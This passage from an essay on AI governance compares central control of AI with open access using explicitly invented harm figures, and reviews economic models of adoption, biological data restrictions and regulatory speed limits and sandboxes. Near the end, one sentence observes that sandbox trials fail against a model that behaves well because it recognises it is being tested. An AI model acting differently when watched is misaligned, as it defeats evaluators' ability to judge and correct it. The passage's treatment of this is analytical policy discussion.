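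The authority would also have small failures of its own, as AI developers did in 2026. These would add to the harm it causes, but it could learn from them.

Keeping AI from most people also deprives them of its benefits. In the case where the organisations start at 0.2 per cent and nothing transfers, they do 336 units more harm than the authority over thirty years. Wide access would make up for this if its benefits were worth a little over 11 units a year. If a catastrophe does a million units of harm, the benefits would have to be worth about 957 units a year.

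The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, showed that benefits and learning interact. In his model, people discover whether AI is harmful only by using it. Suppose that using it brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that there is a 35 per cent chance that it also does damage of 4, and that the second period counts nine-tenths as much as the first. Using it in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 4, or −0.4. But people then know whether it is safe. They continue if it is and stop if it is not, so the second period has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59. The expected total is about 0.19, so the initial expected loss is worth accepting for the information.

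If they cannot stop, they also face a 35 per cent chance of losing 3 in the second period. The expected result falls to a loss of 0.76, so they would do better to wait. Gans therefore favours faster adoption where people can reverse it and more caution where they cannot.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reached a more cautious conclusion than Gans, mainly because they assumed that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. Waiting then gives up some benefits but no information. They found that society should adopt such a technology gradually, and speed up only once it is fairly sure that no disaster will come. When the possible damage is large, a more powerful technology calls for slower adoption, because its power also makes a disaster worse. They and Gans disagree about the fifth premise of the argument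 from learning, which concerns whether people can get the information without the failures.

**Aversion to disaster.** The model counts one loss of 10,000 units as no worse than 10,000 losses of one unit. Most people would disagree, since a society can absorb many small losses that it could not survive all at once. Counting each unit of a catastrophe ten times has the same effect as moving from the first row of the break-even table to the second. Small failures matter less, and the arrangement less likely to cause a catastrophe gains an advantage, which favours the authority only if the organisations' risk of catastrophe is higher.

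The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model has no special aversion to large losses but still chooses to go slowly, because some of the damage would be irreversible. They note that in the economist Charles Jones's model of AI and human extinction, the answer depends crucially on how averse people are to risk.

Overestimating the risk of catastrophe can also lead a planner to choose the more harmful arrangement. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers the case of a regulator who dramatically overestimates a catastrophe's probability or severity. Suppose a planner believes that nothing transfers and that the organisations' risk is 0.2 per cent a year, when it is really 0.05 per cent. The planner will choose the authority, with an expected 296 units of harm, over the organisations, which would have caused about 199.

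### Restricting only a few capabilities

Trial and error is a good method only where people can withstand the errors. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that nearly all the mathematical theory of learning assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. Most algorithms in its field try every possible action and see what works. For high-stakes uses, the paper proposes letting the learner ask a supervisor for help.

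The same reasoning suggests a mixed design, in which a central body restricts the few capabilities that could cause an irrecoverable failure and leaves everything else open to trial and error. Acemoglu and Lensman's model formally supports such a design. In the model, each sector should adopt the technology once the damage it could cause there falls below a threshold, which rises as people become more confident that no disaster is coming. Ideally, a government would tax each sector according to its dangers. If it cannot, it may do better to ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

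A mixed design still has the 50 units of ordinary harm, and its catastrophic risk is the custodian's risk plus whatever remains in the open part. The break-even point from the invented numbers still applies, so the mixed design does less harm than full central control if those two risks add up to less than 0.083 per cent a year. A custodian with a short list of capabilities might have a risk of 0.06 per cent, since it has fewer staff to watch and less power to abuse, and the open part might have a risk of 0.02 per cent. The total harm would then be about 287 units, compared with 296 under the central authority. The difference is small, but people also keep most of the benefits.

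The most detailed proposals of this kind concern biology. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026) proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data that could help AI models design dangerous pathogens. Governments would regularly reassess the restrictions, and scientists would keep open access to data in almost all other fields. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, applies a similar idea to software. The riskier the tool, the more users would have to prove about who they are and why they need it. Developers would have to balance security against fair access.

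Even a narrow restriction can do harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic critique from the University of Virginia, examines how the *Science* proposal would have worked early in the outbreak. In January 2020, vaccine developers started work from a genome that scientists had posted online for anyone to use. A slow approval process might have delayed them, so the scheme would need an exception for releasing data within hours, and that exception would be the obvious thing for a thief to exploit.

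Kapoor and Narayanan, in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, doubt that such restrictions would stay narrow. To keep a capability out of everyone's hands, a government would have to control open-weight models, then paid access to the best closed ones, and perhaps the movements of researchers. They ask advocates of restrictions to say in advance where the controls would stop. As a precedent, they cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which went as far as a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

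For biology, they would rather put the barriers at later steps in an attack. Someone who has learned from a model how to make a pathogen still has to buy materials, find equipment and acquire practical skill. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to get past these controls with AI. These controls restrict a few purchases without restricting the models. They work only if the materials stay hard to get, and screening gives no protection against an order it misses.

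Restrictions on AI capabilities also tend to weaken. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner explains that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. A regime that tries to restrict a fixed capability indefinitely would therefore become more intrusive and less effective over time.

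Bernardi and colleagues also expect restriction to become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and they see adaptation as a complement to restriction. Toner calls the interval before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She would lengthen it with limited delays and better forecasts. She would also use it to improve defences, for example by stockpiling protective equipment and helping power grid operators.

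Judging by the invented numbers, what people do with the delay matters much more than the delay itself. Suppose that for five years only the authority holds the dangerous capability, at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, while the organisations keep correcting their ordinary failures. Everyone then gets the capability, and the organisations' risk starts at the same 0.2 per cent, less whatever they have already corrected. The share of risk that must transfer for this plan to do less harm than permanent central control falls only from 70 per cent to about 65. Most of the harm comes from the risk that small failures never reveal, and that risk remains when the delay ends.

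If defenders also use those five years to halve that hidden part, the required share falls to about 24 per cent. They would have to do it without waiting for failures, through measures such as filtered air and faster vaccines, which Buterin favours.

Regulators could also control the pace of a technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who learns about a technology both by allowing wider use and by waiting. Wider use is risky because nobody can reverse it, and waiting delays the benefits. The best protection against the worst case was a cap on how far a company may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. The company may go more slowly, and the regulator does not need to know what the company knows or wants. The cap would have to be enforceable, and the regulator would have to learn something from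 each step before allowing the next.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) proposed that a regulator first decide whether to release a system immediately or test it in a sandbox, a restricted setting where testers can watch it. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Both this and the speed limit let people learn from limited use while they can still stop. Neither would help with a model that behaves well in the trial because it recognises that it is being tested.

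Toner accepts a similar limit to her own proposal. Societies usually adapt to tools that help people do harm, but she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems more capable than people. She also doubts that it would be enough if several new dangers arrived within a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes existing efforts at resilience as "uneven and largely untested". It treats them as an extra layer of defence, on top of safeguards in the models and the companies that build them.
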